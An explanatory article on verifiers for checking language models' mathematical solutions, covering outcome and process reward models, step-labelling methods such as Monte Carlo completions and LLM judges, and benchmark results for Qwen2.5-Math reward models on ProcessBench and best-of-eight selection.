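# Generative verifiers and discriminative reward models for checking mathematical reasoning

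## What does it mean for a model to check a mathematical solution?

A large language model solves a mathematics problem by writing a solution in ordinary text, one word or part of a word at a time, usually ending with a final answer. The model chooses each word partly at random, so a second attempt at the same problem may use different steps and reach a different answer. A verifier is a model that reads the solution and judges whether it is correct. The model that wrote the solution is the solver, which papers often call the policy or the generator.

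Verifiers come in two main kinds. A discriminative verifier reads the solution once and outputs only a number. A generative verifier writes a critique, and its verdict is part of that text or follows from it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), uses roughly this division. Both kinds are often called "reward models" because developers also use the verdict as a reward when they train a solver by trial and error.

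### Why a checker is useful

Benchmarks usually come with an answer key, so a few lines of code can check a solution by comparing its final answer with the key. Outside benchmarks, there is usually no key. A program such as Lean can still check a formal proof written in its own strict language, but no equivalent exists for solutions in plain English.

A model often reaches the right answer in at least one of its attempts, but without an answer key it is hard to tell which one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempt 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one attempt was right on 82.9% of the problems. With 10,000 attempts, the figure was 98.44%. They also tested three common methods for picking one answer per problem without the key. Over the same increase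 in attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems correct to 41.41%.

So for more than half of the problems, a correct answer existed but the selection missed it. This result calls for some caution because the reward model in that test was a general-purpose one, not one built for mathematics. Still, there do seem to be soundly reasoned solutions for a better verifier to find. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to easier, grade-school problems, and over 90% had valid reasoning.

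### Picking one answer out of eight

Suppose a solver writes eight solutions to the question "How many diagonals does a regular octagon have?" The right answer is 20, because there are 28 ways to pair up the corners and 8 of those pairs are sides. A solution that doesn't subtract the sides gives 28. One that multiplies 8 corners by 5 diagonals each, without correcting for counting every diagonal twice, gives 40. A verifier then scores each solution between 0 and 1.

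| Final answer | Solutions | Verifier scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (wrong) | 4 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 20 (right) | 3 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 40 (wrong) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, keeps the most common final answer and needs no verifier. Here it returns the wrong answer, 28. Best-of-N (here best-of-8) keeps the solution with the highest score, so it returns 20.

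Weighted voting combines the two. Each solution $y_i$ votes for its own answer, with the verifier's score $r(y_i)$ as the weight. The chosen answer is the $f$ with the largest total, $\sum_{i:\,\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=f} r(y_i)$. The answer 20 wins by 2.00 to 1.00.

Suppose the verifier mistakenly gives the lone solution ending in 40 a score of 0.95, and the other scores stay the same. Best-of-8 then returns 40, while weighted voting still returns 20. One bad score can be enough to make best-of-N return a wrong answer, and a larger N gives more chances for such a score to occur. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported a similar effect in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The answers selected by their six-billion-parameter verifier improved as the number of solutions grew to 400, then got worse. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that happened to get high scores.

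Voting has a different weakness. If 28 really is this solver's most likely answer, a thousand more samples will only make voting more likely to select it. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of voting approaches a limit as the number of samples grows, and that for plain voting this limit depends only on the solver. Weighted voting has a higher limit as long as the verifier gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Both kinds of voting also need final answers that a program can match exactly, so neither works for proofs.

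None of these methods can return a right answer that the solver never wrote. That ceiling is pass@N: the share of problems on which at least one of N solutions is right. Researchers often estimate it from a larger pool. If $c$ of $n$ solutions to a problem are right, the chance that a random handful of $k$ contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For the octagon problem, where 3 of the 8 solutions are correct, the chance of having at least one correct solution is 37.5% with one solution, 64% with two and 93% with four. With all eight it is 100%, and the only difficulty is choosing a correct one.

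### Three separate choices

Whoever builds a verifier has to settle three things, and debates about verifiers often run them together.

Verifiers differ in the form of their verdict, which can be only a number or a written check. They also differ in how much of the solution each verdict covers. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. To rank whole solutions with a PRM, the user combines the step scores, often by multiplying them. Finally, the verifier can be a separate model or the solver itself.

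A verifier can score whole solutions or single steps, and in either case it can be separate from the solver or share weights with it. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate verifier that gives a number for the whole solution. They contrast it with the work of Shen and colleagues from the same year, who trained one model both to write solutions and to rank them. The standard example of scoring single steps is the PRM that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained on human labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. AlphaMath, a 2024 system, also scores single steps, but it uses a small extra layer on the solver, so the solver and verifier share most of their weights.

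*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes GenRM, ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which all reason in text before they judge. GenRM judges whole solutions, and the other two judge steps. The survey also covers Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model writes the reasoning and assesses it. In the earlier and simpler self-verification method of Weng and colleagues, a model checks its own conclusions, which improves its reasoning according to *TextualVerifier* (2025).

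| Verdict | Covers | Separate model | The solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Whole solution | Cobbe and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
| Number | Each step | Lightman and colleagues | AlphaMath |
| Written check | Whole solution | GenRM | Weng and colleagues |
| Written check | Each step | ThinkPRM, GenPRM | Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models |

If a paper compares a PRM that outputs numbers with a generative verifier that judges whole solutions, the two differ on two of the three choices in the table, so if one performs better, you can't tell which difference was responsible.

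The third choice is not clear-cut either. Cobbe and colleagues kept separate weights for the solver and verifier, but they started the verifier as a copy of the solver and then trained it further, because this worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. Such a verifier counts as a separate model in the table, but it may well share some of the solver's weaknesses.

A generative verifier does not need special training. Researchers can prompt a general language model to find mistakes in a solution, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge.

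### Two ways to measure a verifier

The older measure is accuracy after selection. The verifier chooses one of N solutions to each problem, and its score is how often the chosen answer matches the key. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used this measure with eight solutions per problem from Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Averaged over seven benchmarks, majority voting scored 66.2%, and pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the eight, was 74.7%. A verifier worth using has to score between those two figures, a range of 8.5 points.

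The gap between voting and the ceiling depends heavily on the benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, voting got 96.7% and the ceiling was 98.1%, so even a perfect verifier could add only 1.4 points. On MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, it could add 4.9 points. Many later comparisons use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is trivial, but a paper has only 15 problems, and a single problem moves the score by almost 7 points.

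Accuracy after selection counts a verifier's choice as correct whenever the final answer is right, however bad the reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests directly whether a verifier can find errors in the reasoning. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

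One case asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The answer is 152. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but the next step uses the rule $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which has the wrong sign, and everything after it depends on that error. A verifier gets credit only for identifying the exact step where the error occurs. The test ignores later steps because a step can follow logically from a false premise, which makes it unclear whether to count it as correct.

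Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the labels. Up to five annotators examined each solution, and three had to agree on where the error was. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that didn't reach this agreement, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

Among solutions with correct final answers, the share labeled as containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so these rates may not apply to today's best solvers. They still show why a correct final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems.

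The score on ProcessBench is an F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: $a$ on flawed solutions and $b$ on flawless ones.

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

On the GSM8K part, Zhang and colleagues' largest PRM found the first error in 78.7% of the flawed solutions and found no error in 97.9% of the flawless ones. The harmonic mean of these two figures is 2 × 78.7 × 97.9 / (78.7 + 97.9), or about 87.3, which is close to their ordinary average of 88.3.

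Using F1 instead of the ordinary average matters a lot when a verifier is much better at either finding errors or clearing flawless solutions. Another model in the same comparison found 4.0% of the errors in the Omni-MATH part and cleared 95.0% of the flawless solutions. Its ordinary average is 49.5, which sounds mediocre but usable. Its F1 is 7.7, which much more fairly describes a verifier that accepts nearly every solution. A verifier that rejects every solution has an F1 of zero because it clears no flawless ones.

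A generative verifier can write down the number of the wrong step. With a discriminative PRM, the evaluator has to pick a threshold and treat the first step that scores below it as the wrong one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. For two of the PRMs they tested, Zheng and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part. Small differences between published scores may therefore come from the threshold.

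### How the field got here

Most later work builds on a method from 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K and trained a GPT-3 model on its problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions, and the top one became the answer. A six-billion-parameter solver with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter solver alone, so the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. But the verifier may not have been checking very deeply. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and the team suspected that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues.

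Marking by final answer also rewards solutions that reach the right answer despite mistakes, which raised the question of whether labels on individual steps would work better. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in GSM8K solutions, and the team used 1,560 of these solutions to train a PRM. Selecting solutions with the PRM left 14.1% of final answers wrong, nearly the same as the 14.8% with an ORM. Surprisingly, the ORM's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It seems that on easy problems, a model can learn something about good steps from final answers alone.

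Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a much clearer result on the harder MATH problems. Their PRM reached 78.2% accuracy when selecting among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat both an ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. The PRM and ORM were trained on different data, so this comparison was not quite fair. They ran a second comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results at every dataset size. The researchers think the earlier study found a tie because it had few step labels.

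Their step labels became PRM800K, a dataset used to train many later verifiers. It contains about 800,000 human judgments (positive, negative or neutral) on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The team mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that their current PRM had rated highly, because these expose the PRM's mistakes. Only about 14% of the solutions end in a correct answer. To get enough problems, the team also moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training set. The remaining 500 became a standard test set, usually called MATH-500.

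Labels like these are expensive and imperfect. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that labellers qualified by agreeing with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. That figure is a worst case inferred from an entrance test, not a measured error rate. The expense is the more pressing problem. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), most step labels now come either from human annotators or from sampled continuations, where a model finishes the solution several times from a given step and the label depends on how many attempts reach the right answer. Alibaba's Qwen team began with sampled continuations, which need no human labellers.

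## How is a discriminative reward model built, and what did Qwen do?

The Qwen team built its verifiers from language models that it had already trained to write mathematical solutions. It replaced the layer that picks the next word with one that returns a number, then trained the resulting model on marked solutions. The architecture is simple, and most of the difficulty was in marking the solutions.

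### From next word to number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token it computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. The model's last layer, the language modelling head, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token.

To build a discriminative verifier, a developer replaces the language model's output head with a much smaller one. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an outcome model whose head is two linear layers that map a hidden state to a single number. The layers underneath keep their weights, so the verifier starts with what the solver had learned about algebra.

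A discriminative reward model can keep the language model's ordinary head. Lightman and colleagues kept GPT-4's head and trained the model to predict one token after each step, standing for positive, negative or neutral. They used the probability of "positive" as the score. Their PRM still counts as discriminative because it never writes out a check of the solution. They needed low learning rates to keep training stable, since classifying steps is very different from writing text.

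### The outcome model: ranking six solutions

For Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, Yang and colleagues gathered 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems and sampled six solutions to each. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They dropped problems whose six solutions were all right or all wrong, because these gave the model nothing to rank. To keep the rest from being too easy, they mixed in solutions from earlier versions and other sizes of their solver.

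The training loss compares solutions to the same problem. If $k$ of the six are correct, the loss for that problem is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k(6-k)} \sum_{y^+}\sum_{y^-} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^+$ runs over the $k$ correct solutions, $y^-$ runs over the $6-k$ wrong ones, and $r$ is the verifier's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the difference between two scores to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the verifier's probability that the correct solution is the better of the two. Each problem has $k(6-k)$ pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, which is 5 pairs when one solution is correct and 9 when three are. Dividing by that number keeps problems with more pairs from dominating.

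Suppose the correct solution scores 4 and the wrong one 2. Then $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88 and the pair adds a loss of 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and with the two scores swapped it is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of correct solutions relative to wrong ones, most strongly for pairs ranked in the wrong order.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all six scores would not change it, so the scores have no natural zero, and nothing forces the scale for one problem to match the scale for another. Qwen's model card for the outcome model shows a correct solution to a word problem about duck eggs with a score of 3.75. You can compare that score with those of other solutions to the same problem, but on its own it doesn't tell you whether the solution is right. Best-of-N works fine with such scores, but weighted voting must first convert them to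 positive weights. The model also has no built-in threshold for rejecting all the candidates.

Yang and colleagues describe the model as giving feedback on intermediate steps. Its labels, though, come entirely from final answers.

### The process model: a score after every step

Qwen built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B from the Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct solvers of the same sizes. According to Qwen's model card, the user splits a solution into steps at the blank lines and puts a special marker token after each step. At each marker, the new head outputs two numbers, one for "wrong" and one for "right", and a softmax converts them into probabilities. The probability of "right" is the step's score. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so later steps don't affect a step's score, and a single pass through the model gives all the scores.

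The loss at each marker is the cross-entropy. If $p_t$ is the score for step $t$ and the label $c_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell_t = -\big[c_t \log p_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Unlike the ranking loss, this loss applies to each step separately and gives the score a fixed meaning, so a threshold such as 0.5 makes sense.

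The model card includes an example in which neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, later paint a third of them white, and then add 18 more pink ones. At the end there are 30 pink flamingos and 6 white ones, so the answer to the question of how many more are pink than white is 24. The sample solution goes wrong in its second step, where it adds the 6 white flamingos to the 12 remaining pink ones and reports 18 pink. Its final answer is 30. The PRM gives the four steps scores of 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0.

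So the PRM finds the error, but it also gives high scores to the last two steps, which are correct except that they start from a wrong total. This fits how Zhang and colleagues prepared the data: they deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong, to avoid confusing the model, so it had no labels showing how to score such steps. Lightman and colleagues also labelled only up to the first error, partly to limit the cost of human labelling.

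### Three sources of step labels

No answer key exists for individual steps. Developers have used people, sampled completions and other language models to label them.

The human labellers for PRM800K saw the right final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to it. They marked a step positive only if it was correct, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. "Positive" is therefore a little narrower than "correct", since a true statement that skips too much work could fail.

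*Monte Carlo labels* come from sampling completions and checking them against a known answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used them to build PRM training data automatically, and Zhang and colleagues followed its method. They started with about 500,000 problems with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each. After each step, they had a Qwen model finish the solution eight times. The soft label is the fraction of these completions that reached the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one did and 0 otherwise.

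Take the octagon with its 20 diagonals again, and a solution that ends in 40. The completion counts here are invented for illustration.

| Step | Really correct? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each corner has 5 diagonals | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| So there are 8 × 5 = 40 diagonals | No | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The answer is 40 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the second step, two of the completions halve the total to correct for counting every diagonal twice. The hard label therefore marks the step as correct and places the first error one step too late.

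The underlying problem is that the count measures how likely the solver is to succeed from this step, not whether the step is correct. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a value model, which predicts future success, from a PRM, which should judge the steps already written. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels partly becomes a value model.

This method can mislabel a step more often than not. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that the completing model succeeds only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, so the step usually gets the label "wrong". If a step is wrong but the model recovers from it 10% of the time, at least one of eight completions succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so the step usually gets the label "correct".

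A stronger completing model would reduce the first kind of mistake but could easily increase the second. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that the labels depend heavily on which model writes the completions, and that wrong steps are rated too highly when the model later corrects itself. It proposes correcting for this overrating and revising the labels repeatedly during training.

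Monte Carlo labels also take a lot of compute. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that labeling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 completions. In their experiments, collecting labels this way took 38.8 times as many FLOPs as training an outcome model.

*Judge labels* come from LLM-as-a-judge. Zhang and colleagues prompted the general model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to analyse each paragraph in order, recalculating where needed. When it finds an error, it must explain it, suggest a correction and stop. The prompt contains the problem and the solution but no answer key, so this method also works on problems with unknown answers.

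### Which labels teach a PRM to find errors?

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from each source and tested them on ProcessBench. The table gives F1 scores.

| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440k | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 860k | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
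| Judge (Qwen data) | 860k | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264k | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, because those PRMs learned from the same 860,000 solutions and only the labels differed. Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems, and judge labels did far better on the two hardest sets. This roughly fits the arithmetic above. On an easy problem, a completion from a correct step almost always succeeds, so whether completions succeed nearly matches whether the step is correct.

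The Omni-MATH results show the same pattern. The PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54.4% of the error-free solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on judge labels. The Monte Carlo PRM also found fewer of the errors (12.1% against 22.3%), and it seems to have learned to treat difficult steps as wrong.

The human labels won with less than a third as many samples, but this comparison is less clean. OpenAI's solver wrote those solutions, and the team had picked many of them because they fooled an earlier PRM. Part of the advantage could come from more instructive mistakes and not from better labels. Still, all the human-labelled problems came from MATH, and the resulting PRM also led on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, so it had learned something that carried over to harder problems. (When the task was to pick the best of eight solutions, the PRM with Qwen's Monte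 Carlo labels came out slightly ahead.)

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Qwen used consensus filtering to reduce the noise. Zhang and colleagues ran both the Monte Carlo method and the judge on every solution, and kept a solution only if the two agreed on where the first error was. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these found errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

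It makes sense that agreement is informative, because Monte Carlo labels go wrong through lucky or unlucky completions and a judge goes wrong by misreading an argument, so the two are unlikely to pick the same wrong step by accident. But the filtered set only matched the judge's labels used alone, so the experiment shows that filtering saves training data, not that it gives better labels. Filtering also requires running both labelling methods on every solution, and it probably throws out many of the hardest ones, where two imperfect labellers tend to disagree.

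The released PRMs use this recipe, which blurs the line between discriminative and generative verifiers. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote critiques of the training solutions, and those critiques determined which solutions were kept. Qwen's PRM never receives the critiques themselves, but it learns to reproduce in a single pass some of the judgments that the other model reached by writing them. This is a partial form of distillation.

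Qwen used written checking once, during data preparation, whereas a generative verifier writes out a check for every solution. Good results from a discriminative PRM like this one therefore aren't evidence that written checking is unnecessary. The released 7B model scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a judge, scores 61.2, so the PRM is not simply a compressed copy of its judge.

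### Hard or soft labels?

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on hard and soft labels, using 3 million Monte Carlo samples and the 1.5 million that survived consensus filtering. There was little difference before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward, both for finding errors and for choosing among eight solutions, even though a soft label of 0.25 carries more information than a hard label of 1.

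They offer two reasons. First, a step is either correct or incorrect, so giving a correct step a target of 0.6 because the rest of the problem is hard blurs the distinction the PRM should learn. Second, eight completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate from a step. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will be 25% or lower, or 75% or higher, about 29% of the time.

They also varied how many of the eight completions had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Performance fell steadily as this number rose, so the most lenient rule, which marks a step wrong only if all eight completions fail, worked best. This rule marks many wrong steps as correct because a solver can recover from them, but with filtering, the judge may catch those steps.

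The case against soft labels isn't conclusive, because Qwen paired hard labels with cross-entropy and soft labels with mean squared error, so the loss function changed along with the labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels with cross-entropy, taking the Monte Carlo fraction directly as the target probability. It argues that the model then learns more from fractions near 0 or 1 than from uncertain ones near 0.5. (Its training problems include MATH-500, normally a test set, so a MATH-500 score would be weak evidence of that PRM's quality.) Which view is right depends largely on what the score should mean. The fraction is the natural target for predicting whether a solver will succeed from a given step, but not for judging whether the step is valid.

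### From step scores to one score

Developers can turn a PRM's step scores into a score for the whole solution by multiplying them, taking the lowest, or using the score of the last step. The flamingo solution is wrong, and the product and the minimum both come to about 0.19, but the last step gets a perfect 1.0.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score this way. The product slightly favors short solutions. For example, five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, while twenty give 0.67. Using the minimum score avoids this bias, but it reflects only the worst step. In their tests, the minimum came out only 0.6 percentage points below the product.

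When a PRM is trained on Monte Carlo labels, each score is a forecast of the final outcome. A flawless solution to a hard problem might get scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The early scores are low because a solver at that stage could still fail, and the last is high because the solver has clearly succeeded by then. The product is only 0.27 because the problem is hard, even though every step is correct. The last score already takes the whole solution into account, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using it alone for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

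Their own results only partly support this advice. The table shows average best-of-8 accuracy with the 7B solver. It includes two PRMs from outside Qwen also trained on Monte Carlo labels, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B.

| PRM | Labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
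| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge agree | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The last-step rule helps Qwen's Monte Carlo PRM but not the two from outside Qwen. With solutions from the 72B solver, most gaps among Qwen's PRMs shrink to a few tenths of a point. The theoretical argument for matching the rule to the labels is sound, but it's safer to test all three rules on problems with known answers.

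### Newer ways to label

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as still the central challenge for PRMs. Most recent proposals try to do without the completions, the answer key or both.

Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels altogether. They keep two copies of a language model, freeze one as a reference, and train the other on whole solutions marked right or wrong. The score of a solution $y$ is

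$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained and frozen copies give to the text, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score therefore splits into one part per step, and an outcome model doubles as a PRM.

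In their tests on MATH-500, it selected better answers than their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, and adding step labels didn't improve it further. But two PRMs built this way, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, did poorly at finding errors when Zhang and colleagues tested them on ProcessBench. Both had an average F1 of about 31, and even on GSM8K they judged fewer than half of the error-free solutions to be correct.

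*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to a generative verifier. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict on each step and on the whole solution, but training rewards only the overall verdict. The step verdicts can then serve as labels.

A PRM can also be trained on step labels and outcome labels together. In one approach, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* adapts as a baseline, the PRM predicts $h_t$, the probability that the first error occurs at step $t$ if there was none before. The probability that a solution of $T$ steps has no error is then $S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$. If only the final answer is known, the loss is $-\log S_T$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-S_T)$ for a wrong one. The loss for a wrong answer trains the model to predict an error somewhere in the solution,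 but doesn't specify the step. The weakness of this approach is that a right answer reached by bad reasoning trains the model to treat every step as correct.

Information-based labels keep the answer key but drop the completions. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how a step shifts a language model's expectations about the final answer. For a problem $q$, a step $s$, the right answer $A$ and $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$, the label before rescaling is

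$$\log\frac{p(A \mid q, s)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}.$$

A step that doubles the right answer's probability and halves each wrong answer's gets $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, and a step that changes nothing gets 0. The model only computes probabilities for answers it is given, which takes much less compute than writing eight completions. Compared with Monte Carlo labelling, the method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens.

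PRMs trained on these labels averaged 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same 80,000 solutions. With only the right-answer term and no wrong answers, the PRM ranked correct steps above wrong ones less often than random guessing would.

The gain over Monte Carlo labels is less certain than the F1 scores suggest. Lee and colleagues also report the AUC, which needs no threshold and is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The two PRMs had almost the same AUC (0.765 and 0.759). The labels also still mix up correctness with usefulness, because a valid step gets little credit if it doesn't make the known answer easier to guess.

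In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a PRM without step labels or an answer key. They guess where a solution's first error is, then write a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the suspect one. An ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns a probability to those signs. They train the PRM, which is built on the same model, to propose error positions that make the signs probable.

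The team's important addition is to score about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples. But the signs also become very probable if every solution gets the same verdict, whatever the errors are, so the team added a penalty for batches in which more than roughly three quarters of the verdicts are "wrong at the first step" or "no error".

The resulting PRM scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench, from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. The same language model, scoring the signs for one solution at a time, got 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6. This baseline writes no critique, so it is weaker than a judge that reasons in text. The method is also not entirely "unsupervised". Its training solutions came from PRM800K without their labels, but OpenAI had selected them using answer keys and a PRM trained on human labels.

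The unsupervised PRM chose among eight solutions as well as one that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on the human labels (60.1% against 60.0%). All ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, whether their labels came from people, completions, outcomes or no outside source.

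## How good are the Qwen2.5-Math process and outcome models?

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues published tests of Qwen's models on two tasks: picking the best of eight solutions and finding the first wrong step in a single solution. The 72B outcome model (RM-72B below) and the 72B process model (PRM-72B) were almost level at picking solutions, but the process model scored twice as high at finding errors. Even the small process model (PRM-7B) scored far higher than the outcome model on the second task.

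### Choosing among eight solutions

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks, and each reward model picked one of the eight. A process model's score for a solution was the product of its step scores. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the chosen answer was right. Minerva Math has undergraduate science questions, GaoKao 2023 En has Chinese university entrance questions in English, and MMLU STEM has multiple-choice questions.

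| Benchmark | Voting | PRM-7B | RM-72B | PRM-72B | Ceiling (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| MATH | 87.1 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Minerva Math | 41.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| GaoKao 2023 En | 72.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 80.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.4 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 59.6 |
| College Math | 47.8 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 49.3 | 52.6 |
| MMLU STEM | 73.8 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 90.5 |
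| Average | 66.2 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 74.7 |

PRM-7B beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks. No other PRM of about its size beat voting even on average; their averages ranged from 61.6 to 64.9. But even PRM-72B gained only 3.1 of the 8.5 points between voting and the ceiling.

The process model, PRM-72B, averages 0.4 points higher than the outcome model, RM-72B, which is too small a difference to mean much. RM-72B scored higher on four of the seven benchmarks (GSM8K, GaoKao, OlympiadBench and College Math). PRM-72B's lead depends on Minerva Math, where it scored 3.4 points higher, or nine problems out of 272. Without that benchmark, RM-72B would be ahead by 0.1 points. So for choosing among finished solutions, labelling steps brought no clear benefit over labels taken from the answer key.

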